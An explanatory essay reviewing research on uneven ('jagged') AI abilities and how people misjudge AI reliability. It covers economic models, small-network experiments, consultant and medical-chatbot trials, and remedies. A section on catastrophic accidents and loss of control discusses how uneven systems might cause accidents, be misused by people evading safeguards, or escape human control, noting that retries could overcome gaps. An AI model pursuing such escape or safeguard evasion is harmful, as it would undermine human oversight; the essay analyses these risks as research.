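The most detailed model comes from an economist, Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. It treats all the tasks someone might give an AI system as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points, scattered at random, the system has the exact answer. Everywhere else it estimates the answer from the nearest known point on each side. The right answers follow a Brownian motion, a path made of random steps, so the estimates get worse further from the known points.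 In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

d(X − d) / X

This is zero at both ends, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average. Users see only a figure for overall quality, so they can't tell whether their own task is next to a known point or in the middle of a long gap.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. The bridge alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 8 of every 10 metres on a long span, and the average span underfoot is

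0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen spot on the bridge is more likely to be on a long span than on a short one, simply because long spans take up more of the bridge. In general, if gaps have an average length μ and a coefficient of variation CV (their standard deviation divided by μ), the average gap that users meet is

μ (1 + CV²)

For the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 metres and the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.6, which gives 5 × (1 + 0.6²) = 6.8 metres. When the known points are scattered at random, the CV is 1, and the gaps users meet are, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

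### When to rely on a system without checking

Gans gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and not using the system a value of 0. An answer with expected squared error σ² is worth 1 − σ²/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is low where mistakes are expensive or hard to check. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, the average gap that users meet is 2/λ, and their average error is a sixth of that. Relying on the system for every task is therefore worthwhile only if

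q ≥ 1 / (3λ)

A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight would put the average error at 1/(6λ), half the 1/(3λ) that users experience. If q lies between these two values, an employer who trusts the benchmark will adopt the system, but the employees who rely on it will do worse on average than they would without it.

How much users gain from the system depends heavily on whether they can see where it is reliable. When q is 1/(3λ), Gans's formulas imply that about 38 percent of tasks have an error above the user's tolerance. A user who relies on the system for every task then gains nothing on average, while one who could recognise and avoid those tasks would gain 0.34 per task, about a third of the value of a perfect answer.

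So far, uneven gaps have done harm by raising the average error. Comparing randomly scattered points with fewer, evenly spaced points that give the same average error isolates the effect of unevenness. A user who relies on the system blindly, and whose losses grow in proportion to σ², would find the two systems equally good. For high-stakes users, to whom large errors do disproportionately more harm, Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of σ²/q. This penalty is 50 percent larger with the scattered points.

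In this model, unevenness harms high-stakes users who can't see where the system is reliable, but it benefits users who can. At the same break-even point, and without the extra penalty, users who can see this gain 0.34 per task with scattered points and 0.19 with evenly spaced ones, because the uneven system is almost perfect on more tasks.

### More knowledge and the same relative unevenness

If the pylons were twice as dense, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres. The average span would fall to 2.5 metres and the average length of the span beneath a walker to 3.4, but the ratio between them would still be 1.36, and walkers would still spend 80 percent of their time on the longer spans. Gans concludes that larger models make smaller errors without becoming less jagged in relative terms, and suggests that this is why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

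However, users may care about how often the error exceeds a fixed tolerance rather than about relative unevenness. Starting from the break-even point, doubling the density of known points cuts the share of tasks with errors above the tolerance from 38 to 12 percent, and doubling it again cuts the share to about 1 percent. Intolerable errors would soon become rare, though the remaining ones might surprise people more.

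The constant ratio also follows from assuming that new knowledge is scattered as randomly as the old. A developer who knew where the long gaps were could do much better. Adding a pylon in the middle of every 8-metre span would reduce the average underfoot from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding one in the middle of every 2-metre span would reduce it only to 6.6. The plain average would be 3.3 metres either way, so a benchmark that weights all gaps equally would give developers no reason to prefer splitting the long spans.

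### Do tasks arrive evenly?

The inspection paradox in this form requires tasks to arrive evenly along the line, which Gans states as an assumption. If a share w of tasks falls on the long spans, the average task falls on a span of 2 + 6w metres, which is 6.8 metres when w is 80 percent, 5 when it is 50 percent and 3.2 when it is 20 percent. Users could therefore have a better experience than the plain average suggests if enough of their tasks fall on short spans.

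There are good reasons to expect people to use AI more often for tasks it does well. People probably ask most often about subjects that people also write about, developers train for popular uses, and users drop tasks that have gone wrong before. Bhatia's puzzle solver is an extreme case. A player who started from random boards would almost never meet the nearly finished boards on which it failed, while a player who practised on those boards would meet them constantly. But people may also turn to AI for unusual problems that nobody around them can solve, and many firms have records and formats that were not in any model's training data. Finding out which tendency is stronger requires evidence on how people choose tasks.

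Real benchmarks don't necessarily weight gaps equally either. *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google DeepMind test by Kelly and colleagues, consists of easy questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, plus variations on them, so it probably makes systems look worse at easy tasks than they are in ordinary use. Gans recommends weighting each part of a benchmark by how often people give the system that kind of task. This is sound advice even if the rest of Gans's model is wrong, because it uses data instead of assuming that tasks arrive evenly.

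Users can also learn from experience which tasks are safe. Gans expects them to learn quickly in narrow, repetitive work and slowly in varied work. But cautious users stop trying tasks the AI has failed, so they may not notice when a new version can do them. Gans calls this form of misplaced trust the abstention trap.

### Where the gaps come from

Gans takes the gaps as given. In Bhatia's experiment, the gaps came from missing training data, but the training process itself may also create weak spots.

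Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, develop a theory of why AI abilities improve unevenly. Training adjusts a network in many small steps to reduce its errors on the training objective. An ability that barely affects those errors will improve slowly, however much people value it. Long-range planning, for example, may contribute little to predicting the next word. Since the total amount of training is limited, improving one ability also leaves less training for the others, unless they have enough in common to improve together.

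Shu and Wei offer a proof that concentrating training on a few abilities makes the gains uneven. But they measure the training an ability receives by how much each update should change that ability, which makes the result nearly true by definition. The proof for a whole training run also has a gap, because a minimum gain for each ability does not guarantee a minimum difference between abilities.

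The theory's predictions are more useful, though still untested. Uneven updates early in training should predict uneven abilities later, and should predict them better than model size does. A larger model trained on the same narrow objective should remain uneven. Adding a neglected ability to the objective should improve that ability.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for causes in an experiment with small networks and an artificial game. Each round shows a board with four weights spread over five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch's position determines the probabilities of a low, middling or high total on the next board, which the network has to predict. To do so reliably, it must work out the current total and retain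 information from earlier boards.

The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on some specially constructed sequences of boards they were as wrong as if the switch had been in the opposite position. Tsiokos then tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of slot totals and found that they misclassified 58, 328 and 87. More than 90 percent of these errors were at or next to a boundary between categories, where a small difference in weight changes the right answer.

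A lack of training data does not fully explain these errors. Tsiokos also trained networks to make the prediction and report the slot totals. These networks' predictions misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos fed the reported totals into the prediction and kept the training data the same, the misreads fell to 117, 43 and 39. Before that change, the networks had mostly computed the right totals but had not made full use of them.

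The input format also affected accuracy. Networks given the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. Networks given the same totals as plain numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. Further training could also damage a skill. Tsiokos took networks that added up the weights in a slot perfectly and gave them one more update, aimed only at better predictions. They then added correctly for only 393, 5 and 518 of the 1,555 possible ways to fill a slot.

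These networks have about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos trained only three for each condition, so nobody knows whether the same happens in large language models. Some of the failures also remain unexplained. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that jaggedness always comes from missing data. It also suggests that a model may be able to calculate something in one setting but fail to use it in another, which would make its failures hard to predict from tests of single abilities.

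### One weak step in a chain

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a job has ten steps, and failures are independent. A system that succeeds at every step 94 percent of the time completes the job 54 percent of the time (0.94 to the tenth power). Another system succeeds 99 percent of the time at nine steps and 49 percent at the remaining one. Its average is also 94 percent, but it completes the job only 45 percent of the time (0.99 to the ninth power, times 0.49). For a given average success rate per step, the chance of completing the job is highest when all the steps are equally reliable.

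Mild unevenness barely changes how often a system completes a job with many steps. If ten independent steps must all succeed, a system that is 96 percent reliable on five and 92 percent on the other five completes the job 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for a system that is 94 percent reliable on every step. The harm comes from a single severe weakness, which is easier to see in the lowest score than in a measure of spread.

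The comparison changes if a person who never makes mistakes takes over one step of the job. The table shows how often each system then completes the job.

| Step the person takes over | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 45% |
| One chosen at random | 57% | 50% |
| The weakest | 57% | 91% |

If the person knows which step is weak, the uneven system is far better. It is still better if they pick the right step more than about a quarter of the time. With a person who succeeds at the weak step 80 percent of the time, the uneven system completes 73 percent of jobs.

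These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent. If the same difficult cases cause failures at every step, the even system could complete up to 94 percent of jobs without help, while the uneven one could complete at most 49 percent. Correlated failures therefore put a system with an unrecognised weakness at an even greater disadvantage.

A firm may also know about the weak step and still leave it to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why with an economic model. AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final result. If a person does one of the middle steps, someone also has to check the AI's work before that step. A firm can therefore save money by giving AI a step that a person would do better.

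Data on business processes and occupations fit this account. AI is more likely to carry out a given step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Firms use AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered among others. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but practitioners had documented the order for the business processes. Demirer and colleagues focus on costs, but their model also has an implication for safety. A firm may save money by not supervising a single weak step between strong ones, and the final check will catch a mistake in that step only if the mistake is still visible at the end.

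Combining human and AI judgment can also make decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who sometimes misuse AI advice. If a person's information overlaps little with the AI's, the two together do better than either alone, until the AI is good enough to work by itself. With more overlap, advice from a weak system makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from misuse outweighs the small benefit of the advice. This is an argument for some unevenness, since a system that is strong where people are weak may be a better partner than one with the same strengths as its users.

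### When unevenness is useful

Unevenness is an advantage when only the best result counts. Two independent attempts that each have a 50 percent chance of success will produce at least one success 75 percent of the time. If the chances are instead 90 and 10 percent, the average is the same, but at least one attempt will succeed 91 percent of the time.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, try to exploit this in brainstorming. They gave language models 155 open-ended tasks, such as proposing an experiment that could detect a new force of nature, and counted how many ideas each model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. The models had different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics.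 When the five best models each suggested an idea at every step and another model picked the most promising one, the group outscored every model working alone.

This is weaker evidence for the value of unevenness than it seems, because a group of five uses more computing than one model, and the comparison did not include five copies of the strongest model. Mathur and colleagues also sent the questions in each field to the model with the best score in that field. This matched or beat the strongest single model in every field, but the result was guaranteed because they had chosen the models by their scores on the same questions. A group with the best model from each of five companies did worse than the strongest model alone, so variety did not make up for weaker members.

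The benefit also depends on someone being able to discard the bad results. That is easy in brainstorming, but in a hospital, treating ten patients correctly doesn't undo a wrong treatment given to another.

### Catastrophic accidents and loss of control

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out arguments that unevenness could either raise or lower the risk of the most serious harms. An uneven system could be superhuman at coding or science but lack the common sense to use those skills safely. They call this the Golem Problem, after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders too literally. Such a system might cause an accident by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. It might also be easier to misuse if, for example, it were very good at cyberattacks but bad at resisting users who try to get around its safeguards.

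On the other hand, a system with serious gaps may be unable to carry out a complicated plan by itself. It would depend on people to fill them, and those people would have a chance to notice what it was doing. An uneven system might therefore be less likely to escape human control than one that is competent at everything. Morris and colleagues present both arguments as possibilities and call for empirical research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real-world risks.

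Both arguments could be right, since they mostly concern different harms, but neither is really about the amount of scatter in ability scores. A system with excellent coding and poor judgement is more dangerous than one with the reverse profile, although both can have the same jaggedness index (J). Whether a system can carry out a plan without people depends on its lowest score among the abilities the plan requires.

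Gaps in ability may also protect people less than the argument suggests. A step the system is bad at stops a plan only if the system can't try again. If each attempt independently has a 49 percent chance of success, the system would succeed within five tries 97 percent of the time. The protection is stronger when the ability is close to zero, or when a failed attempt alerts someone. Gaps protect less against misuse, because a criminal can supply the missing skill. Another AI system might also supply it, if models with different strengths can work together as well as Mathur and colleagues hope.

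Dependence on people would not necessarily slow AI development either. Morris and colleagues point out that programming is a major bottleneck in AI research, so a system that is excellent at coding but poor at original ideas could still speed up the research considerably if human researchers provided the ideas. That could bring more capable systems sooner, including ones without these gaps.

These arguments make J hard to use as a warning sign. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the index could be an early sign of safety problems, but they don't establish which direction is worse. On their two example tests, J fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro while the average score rose. This would be reassuring under the Golem argument, because the weaker ability was catching up, but worrying under the argument about dependence on people. Morris and colleagues also say that a rising,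 smoother floor of ability may mean that a model can carry out complex plans. A regulator would learn more by comparing individual scores, for example to see whether a system's judgement is keeping pace with its skill at cyberattacks.

Researchers could test both arguments in simulated workplaces by giving the same agent different tools. One version might lack long-term memory, another might lack a good planner, and a third might have both but run on a slightly weaker model, so that its average ability matched the others'. They could then count how often each version caused an accident, how often it needed a person's help, and how often that person noticed something was wrong.

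## Experiments on what people expect AI to do

In Gans's model, uneven reliability hurts high-stakes users who can't see where a system is reliable. Real users usually have some idea, because they have tried the system on a few tasks and generalise from the results. Several experiments since 2023 have measured how well people generalise this way. Most used models that are now two or three years old, but they are still informative about people, who have changed much less than the models.

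### Generalising from one answer

When people see a model's answer to one question, they form a belief about whether the same model will answer a different question correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the mapping from that answer to that belief the human generalization function.

In an online survey, the researchers asked each respondent to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, literature and law. Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and mainly used those pairs in later rounds. They collected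 18,972 responses.

On new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor given only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also seem to learn more from failure, since BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

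These generalisations can be badly wrong. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that the model could do a basic sum. Meta's Llama 2 answered the economics question correctly but got the sum wrong.

Such mistakes can make a better model more dangerous, as Vafa and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better by any benchmark, but a user who has seen it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of calculus. If that user asks all three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

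To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and compared them with the actual answers of eight models. Their score is

score = E[ yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b) ] / E[ y + α(1 − y) ]

Here E is the average over pairs of questions, y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the belief that it will be right. The number α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. A sensible user would not rely on the model when b is below α / (1 + α). The table gives the scores of five of the models.

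| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50 and 90 percent and the worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

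The reversal is real but tiny, and it doesn't mean that GPT-4 would cause more harm. At the 99 percent threshold, right answers have almost no weight, so the score is close to people's average disbelief in the answers a model gets wrong. People gave those answers roughly a 62 percent chance of being right for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. Because the formula divides by the total weight, making fewer errors doesn't improve GPT-4's score. If a strong model got 20 questions in 100 wrong and a weak one got 60 wrong, people with these beliefs would expect about 12 of the strong model's wrong answers and 37 of the weak model's to be right. A user with a 99 percent threshold also wouldn't act on a 62 percent belief.

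A more cautious conclusion is that after seeing one answer, people are about as bad at anticipating a strong model's errors as a weak one's. Even this depends on using BERT to imitate people. BERT received the text of the questions but not the name of the model, whereas real users would have known that GPT-4 was better than Alpaca.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

The calculus example works because people assume that whatever is easier for them is easier for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and describe it with a simple formula:

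perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI correctly, and if λ is 1, the person treats it exactly like a human being.

One experiment used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for adults recruited online. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the questions. It failed about a fifth of both the easiest and the hardest ones.

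The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on harder questions. They gave it about a 90 percent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly, which was roughly 8 points too high, and 65 percent on the hardest, which was roughly 17 points too low. A separate group of 222 predicted how another person would do, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. However, the most optimistic tenth of this group gave estimates much like those for ChatGPT, so many people may treat ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

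Participants also learned from examples as if they were judging a person. In the regression, seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest questions raised their estimate for another question by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy question lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. These reactions make sense for a student but were not justified for ChatGPT.

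In another experiment, feedback did not fully correct the problem. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a person or to an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded at 78 percent of the easy questions and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded at 66 percent of both. The best policy for the final round of 20 questions was to give the easy half to people and the hard half to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers. Of the 59 participants who worked with a chatbot that had a name and a humanlike manner, 55 percent chose this policy, and 34 percent gave everything to the AI, for an expected 13.2. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that someone who sees the AI beat people at hard questions infers that it is better in general, and so expects it to do better at easy ones too.

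Projection can also drive people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly very helpful. One group saw answers on the right subject, such as where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. The other saw equally useless answers that made no sense to a person, such as advice on baby food. Trust fell 75 percent more in the second group, and 39 percent of that group then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the first. Very few people in either group used it afterwards (1.3 percent of the second group, or about 6 people, and 3.3 percent of the first, or about 15).

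Senseless errors are arguably less dangerous than plausible ones, because a parent who gets irrelevant advice on baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong. A parent could more easily act on a plausible answer to the wrong question. So people may judge an AI system most harshly for errors that would do them little harm.

These experiments also show that people can misplace their trust in an AI that performs about equally well on easy and hard questions. ChatGPT's success rate was almost the same at every level of difficulty, and the AI in the delegation experiment had exactly the same rate on both kinds of question. People misjudged both systems because they expected AI performance to vary with difficulty the way human performance does. An index based on raw scores would not reflect this mismatch. The jaggedness index (J) would reflect it if each level of difficulty counted as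 a task, since the AI was worse than people at the easy questions and better at the hard ones.

An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), tested more directly whether people notice an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses. It found that people expected an agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it. They never fully learned which tasks each agent was good or bad at. If this is typical, users will assume an uneven system is fairly even, and so will overestimate it on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

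### Errors on easy questions

ChatGPT's flat record in mathematics was unusual. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found that questions people find easy are generally easier for models too. Human difficulty is therefore a reasonable first guess at AI difficulty for many tasks, but it is a mistake to rely on it too much.

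Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues mainly asked whether users have a safe zone, meaning a level of difficulty at which either the model makes no errors or people catch the ones it makes. With such a zone, users could hand over all the simple work without worry. The study found that making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not created one. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that, in another change for the worse, such models tend to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question.

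The word "unreliable" in the paper's title could mislead, since the larger models were more accurate on difficult tasks. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describes the problem in a Universitat Politècnica de València press release as a mismatch between where people expect errors and where models make them. Schellaert adds, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that human supervision does not solve this problem, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers at different levels of difficulty.

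The researchers later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that models newer than those in the paper had the same problem, but not how common it was. The Google DeepMind exam is better evidence for current models. The best of them still miss a few of its easy questions, so they are closer to a safe zone but have not reached it. Anyone who looks at a picture of four mugs can see that an answer of five is wrong, but someone who gives a model a thousand such pictures probably won't check them, so these errors may go unnoticed.

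### Confidence in a model's answers

Even if people can't predict a model's errors, they might recognise them once they see the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this compared with the model itself.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Users normally don't see this probability, but the researchers recorded it for multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and for trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. They showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

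People's confidence in a model's answers can fall short in calibration or in sensitivity, a distinction made in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025). If a model is right 60 percent of the time, a user who gives every answer a 60 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Sensitivity matters more for catching errors. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with AUROC, which here is the chance that a person has more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one.

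| Model | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but users received very little of it. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50 to 55 percent right, so a participant who expected their usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROC, however, because AUROC depends only on which answers people trusted more.

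Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model in 39 percent. Few of them were experts, so they had little besides the explanation to judge by. A doctor or an engineer might do better in their own field.

### Consultants using GPT-4

The experiment that gave the jagged technological frontier its name did involve professionals. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7 percent of the firm's individual contributors. The journal version appeared in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023.

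About half the consultants worked on 18 linked tasks for developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do such work well. The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

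| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, AI improved the consultants' work and made them about 25 percent faster. The half who had done worse on a practice task improved more, but the other half improved too. Design students with experience in footwear later graded the same work without knowing who had used AI, and found an even larger improvement.

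Participants did worse on the brand case with AI. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but remarks in the interview notes changed the right answer. GPT-4 tended to miss this when given the materials, and the researchers chose the case for that reason, so they expected it to fail. The new finding was how many skilled people accepted its answer, although they were free to ignore it and most of their colleagues without AI solved the case.

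The mistakes would also have been hard for a manager to catch. Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that such losses can arise because AI does so well on neighbouring tasks. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Each consultant took part in only one half of the experiment and did the practice task without AI. The people who trusted GPT-4 with the brand case had therefore not first seen it do well at designing shoes, although some had surely used ChatGPT before. A repeat could give the same people both kinds of task in random order and test whether they trust the AI more after it has done well. It should also use more than one difficult case, because the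 negative result comes from a single case, which a newer model might well solve.

### Members of the public using medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations. Participants said what might be wrong and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten situations and agreed on the best action for each. Participants used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

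The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full description, and much less well at choosing the action.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | In conversation with a user: mentioned one | Alone: chose the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

With each of the three models, fewer than 35 percent of users' final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were significantly higher, at 1.76 times the users' odds, which implies that a little under half of the control group did so. Users chose the best action less than 45 percent of the time, about as often as the control group.

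Users often left out symptoms, and they often failed to pick out a relevant condition when the model mentioned one. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only 7 of those 16 users added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39 percent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

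The consultants relied on AI where it was wrong, whereas many of these users had a right answer on the screen and didn't use it. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. No user could have known from a single conversation that the advice depended so much on wording.

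Tests without people did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions matched to the ten situations, while fewer than 20 percent of users succeeded in the same situations. When the researchers replaced the users with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real users, and their results were only weakly related to the users' results. A profile built from exam scores would have shown a peak in medical knowledge but missed the weakness that mattered, the models' difficulty getting the relevant facts from a worried layperson.

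Users with some medical knowledge may fare much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found, in a trial with 68 medical students, that those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. On one rare disease, the figures were 85 percent and zero. The two trials don't conflict, because the students were solving a different kind of problem from Bean and colleagues' participants. A student who knows which symptoms matter can tell the model about them and can judge its suggestions.

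The models Bean and colleagues tested are well behind current ones, which may produce better questions. Only a new trial with real users could show how much better questions help, because the models in the first trial already had nearly all the necessary knowledge.

### Did uneven abilities cause the misplaced trust?

None of these experiments varied how uneven a system was while keeping its average ability the same. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a single model, as did Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, but these differed in average ability as well as in shape and scatter. The three models that Bean and colleagues tested also differed in many ways at once, and all three groups of users did about equally badly. The experiments therefore show that people misjudge AI systems, but not that they misjudge uneven ones more.

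Differences between kinds of task don't settle the question either. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small test of software that tracks trust during a session, recorded too much trust on 20 of 27 steps by non-experts in a financial scenario and too little on 12 of 18 steps by non-experts in a legal one. But every session was designed to start with too little trust, and steps within a session are not independent. With numbers this small, the contrast is at most a reason to study several kinds of work in one experiment.

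A proper comparison would be fairly inexpensive, because researchers can simulate the AI. One group could work with an assistant that is right 70 percent of the time on each of four kinds of task. Another could work with one that is right 95 percent of the time on two kinds and 45 percent on the other two. The researchers would tell neither group about the difference, let everyone practise, then count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

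The experiment would need a second uneven assistant with the same scores, and so the same average and scatter, assigned to different tasks. One uneven assistant would be weak at tasks people find hard, and the other at tasks people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that the assistant that is weak at easy tasks would cause far more misplaced trust. If so, knowing how well a system's weak points match human expectations would be more useful than knowing how uneven it is. An uneven assistant that fails where people expect it to might cause less misplaced trust than the even assistant.

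### Remedies

Most attempts to correct misplaced trust give users better information or try to change how they think about the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that a remedy should help people recognise when a system is reliable and adapt accordingly, instead of raising or lowering their trust in general. This distinction is important for uneven systems because a general warning that AI makes mistakes might have stopped some consultants from choosing the wrong brand, but it might also have persuaded others to refuse good help with the shoe task.

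**Uncertainty signals.** Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the model sounded surer. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's. In a hospital, doubting the model would still be valuable if it led someone to ask a specialist.

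This remedy works only if there is some signal of when the model is wrong. A model's internal probabilities can provide one, as they did here, but those of Bhatia's puzzle solver did not. A model's own predictions of how well it will do can also be unreliable. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which both people and four language models overestimated how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a drawing game. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports another study in which even GPT-5 could not reliably predict which tasks it would fail.

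One remedy is to make the AI seem less human. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, 58 participants worked with the same AI described as a neutral "black box", without a name or a typing effect. Only 15 percent of them gave it every question, and 73 percent found the best policy. Among those who saw the humanlike version, the figures were 34 percent and 55 percent. This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, and the change is easy to make. But the sample was small, and the tasks were coloured to show which of two kinds each one was. Real tasks are rarely labelled like that, so users might find it harder to learn where the AI is better.

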